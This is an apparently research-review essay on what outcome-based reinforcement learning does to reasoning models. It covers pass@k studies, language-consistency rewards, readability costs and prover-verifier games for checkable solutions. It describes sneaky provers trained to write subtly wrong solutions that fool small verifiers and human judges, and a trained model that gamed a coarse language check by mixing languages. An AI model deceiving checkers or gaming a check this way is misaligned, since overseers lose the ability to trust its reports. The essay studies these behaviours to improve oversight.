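Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. In one training run on competition problems, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that current outcome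 training makes existing reasoning paths more likely and loses some of them. Models that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than their base model at every k, but the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, and found that training helped at every k. This weakens the mathematical evidence, but Yue's team saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess will rarely pass all the tests. They had also checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Their check on AIME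 covered only about half a dozen problems, so lucky answers could matter more there.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short or poorly targeted. ProRL, a 2025 project, claimed that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard outcome training learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, so it adds structure to bring such problems within reach. Rewarding partial progress is another possible remedy. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let the trained models overtake the base models.

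The clearest evidence of discovery comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a model to rewrite strings of letters with a known set of rules, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The hardest problems needed more basic rewrites than the model's output limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts at every problem, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by inventing valid shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow ae → c and bc → a, it might go straight from bae to a.

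These shortcuts are unfamiliar steps, so a labeler who checked each rewrite against the list of basic rules would reject bae → a, and training on those labels could stop the model from discovering it. The labeler could avoid this mistake by working out which rules the shortcut combined. The same experiment shows the value of judging steps. A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts learned many invalid shortcuts along with the valid ones. GRPO mostly avoided this without step labels, because it also learned from failed attempts, where invalid shortcuts were more common.

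The task required shortcuts by design, so it shows that outcome training can find new methods, but not how often it does so in ordinary mathematics. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model, to simplify logic circuits. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables and on one kind of problem that had never required them in training.

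Results on ordinary mathematics are still mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through training on grade-school problems and argue that it only learned to use its existing knowledge more reliably. Its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Because the model could already solve most of the problems before training, the test could show little evidence of new methods. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that became linked to reasoning only during training, and interprets them as newly built behaviours, though a new internal feature need not correspond to a new way of solving a problem.

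In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices that account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from about 10% to 20% but left pass@256 almost unchanged, at 61.4% against the base model's 61.6%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The combination reached 67.5% at pass@256, significantly above the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be chance. Training had therefore taught the model useful choices that its less varied output did not fully exploit. Zhang and colleagues state that this does not establish whether reinforcement learning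 creates new reasoning paths.

The experiments suggest that outcome training on ordinary mathematics mostly reinforces methods the base model already has, at least in small open models. Larger models may differ. DeepSeek's models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME in early experiments, but its larger models improved substantially. Models may also stop using a new method after learning it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes models that learned an intended strategy in training but fell back on a brittle alternative when the problems became harder.

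Outcome training can also lose methods without step labels. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) found that base models have a range of strategies but mostly use one for each problem, and that training can make the others harder to reach. Estimates of the harm from step labels should therefore count only the lost methods that outcome training would have kept.

That loss could be large even if outcome training never produced anything new. In the two-method illustration, the base model can already use both methods, and the reward determines which one it comes to use most. Outcome reward would reinforce the method that succeeds 90% of the time, but multiplying in the step scores would reinforce the one that succeeds 60% of the time.

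## What readability rewards cost reasoning models

Step labels can steer a model away from methods that its judges do not recognise. Developers also penalise reasoning that people find hard to read. A program can apply this penalty, usually by checking which language the model writes in, so researchers have been able to measure directly how much it reduces performance.

### How R1-Zero wrote

R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers and format, regardless of what the reasoning contained. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, and that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after about 8,000 training steps. In one solution, the model interrupts conventional algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back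 over the problem.

DeepSeek also found that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. The company suggests this may be because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages.

R1-Zero may have mixed languages only modestly. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the 500 MATH problems that Lightman's team had used for testing, in Chinese and in English. R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its Chinese solutions and none of its English ones. R1, which DeepSeek had trained to be more consistent in its language, switched in 27.1% of its Chinese solutions. This conflicts with DeepSeek's account, and Li's team suggest the reason is that they always took the model's most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled more freely. But R1-Zero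 wrote more foreign text in total (0.82% of tokens, against 0.38% for R1), because it stayed in the other language for longer when it switched.

### The language consistency reward

To stop the mixing, DeepSeek added a new reward when it trained R1. It counts the words in the chain of thought and calculates

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words).

DeepSeek adds this number directly to the rest of the reward. A chain of thought with 1,000 words, 900 of them in the target language, earns an extra 0.9. If a correct answer is worth 1, a correct solution scores 2 when it is entirely in the target language and 1.9 when 10% of its words are foreign. A wrong solution entirely in the target language scores 1. These totals leave out the format reward, which is the same for all three.

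Suppose a model succeeds with probability p when it keeps to the target language and with probability q when it mixes, and that a fraction f of its words are foreign when it mixes. The expected rewards are p + 1 and q + 1 − f, so mixing pays only if

q − p > f.

A model that writes 10% of its words in another language must therefore gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from doing so.

This reward has no bias against unfamiliar methods as such. If the model explains both methods from the earlier illustration in the target language, they score 1.60 and 1.90 instead of 0.60 and 0.90, so the better method still scores higher. The performance loss from a language reward is therefore only indirect evidence about the loss from step labels, since it comes from restricting how a model writes rather than from a judge rejecting its method.

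The reward can still have a strong effect through GRPO. Suppose four attempts at a problem are all correct, but three are entirely in one language and the fourth has 10% foreign words. The first three get an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. With outcome reward alone, all four would have an advantage of zero. The advantages are the same if all four attempts fail, so training on a problem that is too hard for the model only teaches it to keep to one language.

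### What DeepSeek measured

DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's written solutions. Language consistency gradually deteriorated when the model was trained without the reward and stayed stable when it was trained with it. With the reward, mathematics performance was comparable and coding performance was slightly worse, though DeepSeek's description does not quantify the coding loss. The company accepted the loss because people prefer readable output.

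The experiment shows that a model can keep to one language without an obvious loss in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about what R1-Zero would have lost. The 7B model had already been trained to imitate long, mostly readable solutions before the test began, so it had less unreadable reasoning to lose. A larger model might also benefit from mixed or compressed text in ways a small one does not. A slight difference between two training runs can be chance, so the coding result needs repeating before anyone attributes it to the readability reward.

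DeepSeek also published scores for the stages between R1-Zero and R1. To make R1, it started again from the base model. It trained the model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with the language reward, and finally trained it further on a wider mix of tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on AIME, a Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO), a set of PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

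| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After the readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Mathematics scores dropped sharply after training on the readable examples, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. Later training fully reversed the drop on AIME but not on CNMO, where R1 finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero. R1 finished 15.9 points above R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench. The data, rewards and amount of training all changed between stages, so we can't tell from these scores how much of any difference came from readability.

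### Forcing a model to reason in one language

Other researchers have imposed a language on models in several ways. Li's team used masking, which blocks every token of the unwanted language while the model writes. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, masked whole scripts, so a model given a question in Hindi might have to reason in Latin letters. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning in the user's language and let the model continue.

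Masks and opening sentences leave the model's training unchanged. Like DeepSeek, two other studies used language rewards during training. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on translated mathematics problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, compared a reward for the whole response with one whose requirements gradually increased.

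Changes in the table are in percentage points unless marked otherwise. Models trained with a language reward are compared with models trained similarly but without one. The Qwen3 rows are averages over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Task | Constraint | Change in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics; coding | Reward for share of target-language words | Comparable; slight loss | *DeepSeek-R1* |
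| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH problems in Chinese | Chinese only, by masking | −5.6 | Li and colleagues |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Chinese college-entrance problems | Chinese only, by masking | Gain | Li and colleagues |
| R1-Distill, 32B | AIME, 11 languages | Opening sentence | −8.5 | Qi and colleagues |
| R1-Distill, 32B | Grade-school mathematics, 11 languages | Opening sentence | +1.5 | Qi and colleagues |
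| Skywork-OR1, 32B | AIME, 11 languages | Opening sentence | −15.2 | Qi and colleagues |
| R1-Distill, 14B to 70B | Logic puzzles in Hindi | Latin script only, by masking | +44% to +115% (relative) | Wang, Lange and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grade-school mathematics in Ukrainian | Language reward | Modest loss | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | General knowledge in Korean | Language reward | −0.5 | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
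| Qwen3-4B-Base | Competition mathematics | Reward for the whole response | −6.1 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Competition mathematics | Gradually rising reward | +0.1 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Competition mathematics | Reward for the whole response | −8.2 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Competition mathematics | Gradually rising reward | −1.8 | Wang, Liu and colleagues |

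None of these models is at the current frontier, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. When a mask forced QwQ-32B-Preview to reason in Chinese, its accuracy fell on the MATH problems but rose on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues think the model had seen many such exam problems in Chinese during its original training. They also warn that masking may itself harm performance, but it can't have done much harm on the exam problems, or the gain would have disappeared.

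When QwQ solved the MATH problems in Chinese without the mask, about 4.3% of its tokens were in another language. If tokens and words are roughly comparable, a gain of 5.6 points is just enough to make that much mixing worthwhile under DeepSeek's reward.

Many of the language switches have ordinary explanations. The English word "undefined" is one token for QwQ, while its two Chinese equivalents are two tokens each and more ambiguous. The model also uses English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it changes language completely when it gets stuck, though it often still fails to solve the problem.

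To find out which language switches matter, Li's team intervened at single points in a solution. They blocked a switch the model was about to make, or forced one where it might have used either language, and compared the final answers with and without the switch. They did this at 2,670 points in solutions to the entrance problems. In 76% of cases, the switch didn't change whether the answer was right. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 382 cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 268.

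Some of those changes probably have little to do with language, since altering any word can send a solution down a different path. But the effects were partly predictable, and some switches seem to help. A small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity to decide when to allow or force a switch, raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the MATH problems and 2.9 points on the entrance problems, although the gains varied considerably across five random splits of the data.

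Outcome training can reinforce language mixing. The same team followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training, and the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have made them more likely. Single-language responses scored higher at the fifth checkpoint, and after that there were no single-language responses left to compare.

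### The pull towards English

Much of the measured loss in performance comes from steering a model away from a language in which it reasons well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that outcome training on Ukrainian problems raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3% as the model switched almost entirely to English. A language reward kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but the model improved less.

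The results on logic puzzles support the same conclusion. Models given questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese did worst when they had to reason in the script of the question, and much better in Latin or Chinese script. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that allowing both of those scripts was no better than allowing only one. So on these puzzles, the models benefited from being able to use a language they were strong in, but gained nothing more from being able to mix two.

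Harder problems can make a model change language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason in the language of the question. The table compares the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from DeepSeek's test, at the lowest level (school mathematics) and the next (late high school and university).

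| Language | Reasoning in the requested language, low → medium difficulty | Accuracy, low → medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |

Accuracy rose on the harder problems, where it should have fallen, as the model abandoned the requested language. This suggests that reasoning in Swahili or Telugu had been lowering its accuracy. The figures do not measure how much a language reward would reduce accuracy, because the study did not force the model to stay in either language on the harder problems, and the problems at the two levels differ. But they suggest that the reduction could be large for a language the model handles badly.

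This drift makes the reasoning easier to follow for an overseer who reads English. Shafique and Marchisio found that Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, kept its reasoning on English questions almost entirely in English up to the hardest level, even as its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%. An overseer who does not read English could have the text translated afterwards, without changing how the model reasons. The large losses in languages that models handle poorly matter to users who want to follow the reasoning directly, but they are little evidence that a model must become unintelligible to people to reason well.

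Reasoning in a single language can still be impossible to follow. A language detector will give the highest score to English text that skips half the argument. A separate test is needed to check whether a weaker model can use the text, a property that *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* calls "weak-to-strong legibility".

### Three explanations for a measured cost

When a readability constraint lowers accuracy, the unreadable text may have helped the model reason. The classifier that improved QwQ's choice of language is small-scale evidence for this. If losing that help explains the entire drop in accuracy, no change to the reward will prevent the drop, and the overseer will have to accept either lower accuracy or less readable text.

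The constraint may instead disturb a habit. A model that has learned to solve problems partly in English may do badly in Japanese at first, then recover with practice. Experiments that mask tokens or insert an opening sentence give it no practice, so they are likely to overstate the lasting loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues did give a 7-billion-parameter model some practice, training it on 100 or 250 worked solutions in each of three languages. It then reasoned in the requested language more often, but still with a loss of accuracy. That loss may be permanent, or 250 examples may be too few.

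The reward may also be badly specified. DeepSeek's formula lowers the score for an English technical term in a Chinese sentence, although many Chinese readers would understand it. It also rewards failed attempts for staying in one language. Flaws like these can reduce accuracy without making the text any easier to follow.

The most informative comparison, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, is between two ways of training a model to reason in a target language. The simpler method gives a correct response a bonus of 0.1 if a detector judges the response as a whole to be in the target language. The gradual method first teaches the model to write about 30% of its reasoning steps in the target language and the rest in English. A correct response then earns the same bonus if the share of its steps in the target language reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 10% and rises by 10 points, up to 95%,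 whenever at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses meet it.

With either method, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 98% of its steps in the target language. But accuracy averaged 38.3% with the gradual method and 31.8% with the simpler one, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only to be correct, so most of the loss under the simpler reward was avoidable. The model trained with the simpler reward also did worse on questions in English (39.8% against 46.1%), which didn't require it to reason in a weaker language, so that reward seems to have done more general damage.

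The gradual method also begins with different training examples, so the schedule may not explain all of its advantage. The researchers tested this by keeping the rest of the method but replacing the rising threshold with a bonus proportional to the share of steps in the target language, which resembles DeepSeek's formula. The model switched language quickly, but it stayed less accurate than the gradual version throughout training and ended only slightly more accurate than the simpler method, so the schedule does contribute. This fits the idea of a disturbed habit, since the model needed time to adapt, but it also shows that the form of the reward affects how much accuracy the model loses.

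The same study contains a clear case of a badly specified reward. The team reproduced an earlier method, M-Thinker, which checks the language of the response as a whole and has a stronger model judge how well the reasoning matches an English version. The trained model learned to write passages full of English and Chinese words, with enough of the target language to pass the language check. When the researchers required 80% of the steps to be in the target language, 38.2% of its responses were both correct and consistent. When they required 95%, only 22.9% were. The gradual method fell much less, from 37.9% to 34.3%. The reward for matching English reasoning probably caused the language mixing, since the simpler reward used the same kind of coarse check without causing it. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the language check could wrongly conclude that the model had become readable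 without losing accuracy.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to reword two kinds of passages without changing their content, then let the model finish each solution. They would rewrite hard-to-follow passages clearly and reword already clear passages to a similar extent. If the model loses more accuracy when the hard passages change, their original wording was helping it reason. If it loses the same amount in both cases, any unfamiliar wording disrupts its reasoning.

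In the second part, researchers would train copies of one model with several readability rewards until accuracy stopped rising, then have people judge how readable the results were. They would also train one copy only on outcomes, and repeat each run to rule out chance.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Rewriting hard passages costs more accuracy than rewording clear ones | Useful work |
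| The loss disappears with longer or more gradual training | Disturbed habit |
| The final loss differs between rewards that produce equally readable text | Badly specified reward |
| The same loss remains under every reward | Useful work |

Whether a model's accuracy depends on odd text in its reasoning could change during training. The model may first produce odd text that has no effect on its answers, then learn to use it because the reward doesn't discourage this. Rewriting the text would leave accuracy unchanged early in training but lower it later. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the rewriting test at several points in training, including some long after the odd text first appears.

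## Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A model can write clear sentences in one language and still produce an argument that nobody can check. Developers can reward checkability more directly by training the model against a weaker model that has to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* and found that the resulting model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a loss known as the legibility tax. Their method uses final answers but no step labels, so the tax does not depend on which steps human labelers recognise.

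### The prover-verifier game

In the game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) scores them. Depending on its instructions, the prover tries to write either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role) that the verifier will accept. The idea comes from a 2021 paper by Cem Anil and colleagues.

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for solution z to problem x. A prover is perfectly checkable if two conditions hold:

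- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x, the verifier gives a score of 0 to any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Completeness requires the verifier to accept one correct solution to each problem, the one the helpful prover writes. The verifier may reject every other correct solution, including all the unfamiliar ones, without breaking either condition. False rejection therefore does no harm in the ideal game as long as each problem has some correct solution that the verifier can follow, but false acceptance is never allowed.

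Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring rule first and the prover then responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are not guaranteed to meet this assumption, so the researchers aimed for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and withstands a limited set of attacks.

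### Rounds and rewards

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. Training used grade-school word problems from GSM8K, plus 100,000 synthetic ones. Half were used to train the verifier and half to train the prover.

Each round begins with a fresh copy of the verifier, which learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. It trains on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then learns to score well against this verifier in both its helpful and sneaky roles. When the sneaky prover finds a trick that fools the verifier, its solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the trick stops working.

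The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for the same problem and role. Solutions below the average get −1, whether right or wrong. A solution above the average gets a reward equal to its margin over the average if it suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky), and the negative of that margin if it does not. The scores in this example are hypothetical, and verifier scores in actual training are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

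| Solution | Verifier's score | Margin over average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover gets a lower reward for the correct but unconvincing solution than for the wrong but fairly convincing one. So the reward used in practice penalizes a prover when the verifier scores its correct solution too low, even though the ideal game allows the verifier to reject correct solutions.

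The researchers also tried a reward that puts correctness first, giving the verifier's score to any solution that suits the role and −2 to the rest. The helpful rewards in the table would then be 2, −2, 0 and −2. Training went worse, and the two roles settled into styles so distinct that a very small classifier could tell which role had written a solution. Kirchner's team suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. They did not tune this version thoroughly, so more tuning may make it work.

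### What the game cost

Training only for correct answers made the prover accurate but hard to follow. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

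The game avoided this. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But it achieved only half of the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for training for correctness alone, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the game achieved half of the improvement, the starting model's accuracy must have been about 40%.

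The human results come from almost 16,000 judgments by 75 judges, minus four whose answers were no better than chance. Judges had 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator, so the experiment tested whether people could check a solution quickly. Some of the extra errors on the correctness-only solutions may be due to their length, and a judge with ten minutes might have done better. The researchers also left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round.

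The legibility tax probably doesn't come from losing unfamiliar methods. Solutions to grade-school problems are quite standardised, as Kirchner and colleagues note, so a model shouldn't need an unusual method to solve them. Two features of the training are likelier causes. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with different instructions, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to produce wrong solutions. The prover also had to reason in the same text that the verifier scored, which Kirchner's team give as a reason their estimate may be too pessimistic.

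Human taste also had some influence. The researchers had first fine-tuned both models on mathematics that included human-written derivations, and they instructed the prover to explain every step. The game went similarly without this fine-tuning, so it doesn't seem essential, but the models' original training data still included human-written proofs.

### How weak the verifier can be

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier that had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover's text degenerated. When asked for the age of a girl's father, one such prover wrote at length about "useful naming conventions" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard for people to judge and the verifier did not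 become more robust. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause of the problems at either size.

Larger verifiers within the workable range were harder to fool. To test soundness, Kirchner's team trained separate provers solely to deceive the verifiers. These attackers could fool a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round, but a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size resisted every attack after the first round, for at least 8,000 training steps.

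The deceptive solutions also became subtler. One problem states that a father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, its arithmetic was correct, but it misread one relationship and calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. In a pilot study, people became worse at catching such solutions as the rounds went on. The study had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Still, training a checkable prover this way also trains the same network to write mistakes that people may miss.

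### A separate translator

To reduce the legibility tax, Kirchner's team suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the solution into a proof that a weaker model can check. This also avoids putting training pressure on the chain of thought, which they feared might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and froze it. A translator then reads the problem and the solver's solution s, and writes a new solution τ(s). A sneaky translator, τ′, also sees the true answer y and tries to write a convincing solution with a different answer. The verifier learns to tell solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones. The translators together maximise

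R = ½ E[ r(v(x, τ(s)), faithful) + r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), wrong) ],

where E is the average over problems. "Faithful" equals 1 if the translation has the same final answer as the solver's solution and 0 otherwise, and "wrong" equals 1 if the sneaky translation's answer is incorrect. The function r is always higher when this second input is 1 than when it is 0, and it then increases with the verifier's score.

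The completeness condition also changes. It now applies only when the translation's answer is correct, in which case the verifier must accept it, so the solver can fail on some problems without making the system uncheckable. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and both conditions hold.

Their solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. They also ran an ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models. The table compares their accuracies with approximate ones from OpenAI's experiment.

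| Model | Kirchner and colleagues | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% (implied) | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correct answers | about 80% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary game | about 60% | 22.3% |
| Solver and translator | – | 56.9% |

The solver and translator together lost 0.1 points, or about one problem in the test set of 1,024. The ordinary game lost almost 35 points and kept only 27% of the improvement from training for correctness. Kim and Lee caution that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of that loss. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason in private first, which might remove much of the loss without a second model.

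The translator's result is also less impressive than it looks, because its instructions include the solver's final answer and ask it to end with that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. This doesn't show that the translator can do the harder task of giving a weaker checker good reason to believe the answer.

Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but in one of their examples the translations leave out a step the verifier needs. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that yesterday's figure is 42 and today's is 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps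 and gives the answer as 126. The verifier can tell which answer is right only by doing the missing step. Here that step is one addition, but on a hard problem it could be the entire difficulty.

A better measure of the remaining tax would be the share of problems where the solver is right and the checker accepts the translation, with the checker's rate of accepting wrong answers fixed at some low level. If the solver were right on 57% of problems and the checker accepted 70% of the correct translations, the overseer would get verified answers to only 40% of problems. The other 17 points would be lost because the checker rejected correct translations, even though the translator had changed no answers.

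A faithful translator also has to defend the solver's wrong answers, and Kim and Lee's solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Their reward is meant to discourage convincing defences of these answers. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above its group's average loses points equal to its normalised score, which can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four. But a translation that scores below average loses a flat 2 points, so the translator still does better by making a wrong answer more convincing than average. Dropping the flat penalty when the solver is wrong would reverse this incentive.

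### What a translation can certify

A translation can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. Suppose a solver claims that a 600-digit number is not prime. If the translator gives two factors greater than 1, anyone with a computer can confirm the claim by multiplying them, without knowing how the solver found them. This eases the worry about unfamiliar reasoning, because the solver can keep a method that no labeler would have approved.

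This approach is less satisfactory when the overseer wants to know why a model chose something. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer. A translator could replace a strange argument with a textbook one and still count as perfectly faithful. This does no harm in mathematics if the textbook argument is valid, but in a business plan the replacement might leave out the consideration that decided the matter.

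Some correct answers may have no explanation short enough to check. This is probably true of many positions in a chess endgame table, since a proof must include a reply to every move the losing side could try. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can rarely justify in words.

The ordinary game penalises a prover for solutions that the verifier finds unconvincing, so the prover may lose the ability to reach them. Separate training preserves that ability in a frozen solver, but the overseer receives an answer without a usable proof and has to decide whether to act on it. If the rule is never to act on such answers, the capability goes unused but remains available if someone later builds a better checker.

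### Harder problems and stronger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on harder mathematics, with one model trained for correctness, another trained to be checkable, and human judges for both. The closest design is in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains a model to write mathematical proofs and uses a trained verifier's score as the reward. The model also assesses its own proof, and training rewards it for reporting mistakes. Without such training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to rate the proof correct even when the external verifier did not. The paper shows that developers can apply a verifier's judgment to theorem proving. It does not measure the legibility tax, because it uses the verifier's score in place of an independent check on a final answer.

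*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* covers harder tasks but compares existing models instead of training new ones. The researchers collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each chain and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the small models less (correlation −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length).

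The relationship is weak and has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 large models but second to last in usefulness to the small models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Across the 12 overall rankings, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The study also used only problems that all the large models had solved, which excluded those that only the strongest could solve, where their reasoning might be hardest to follow.

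Other studies examine whether a weaker checker can check hard material. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had six models judge competition-level proofs that people had already graded. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. Specialised prompts made up much of the difference. This is encouraging for a translator, because its checker would be fairly capable. But nobody had trained a model to produce errors that would fool these checkers, as a sneaky prover does.

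The results are worse when the checker lacks the relevant knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one model challenge another's answers to very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and used the exchange to select answers that deserved more confidence. The selected answers were right 27.9 percentage points more often than the rest when Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, but 7.1 points less often when Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6. According to the paper, Haiku could challenge only what it partly understood, and it let through what it could not evaluate.

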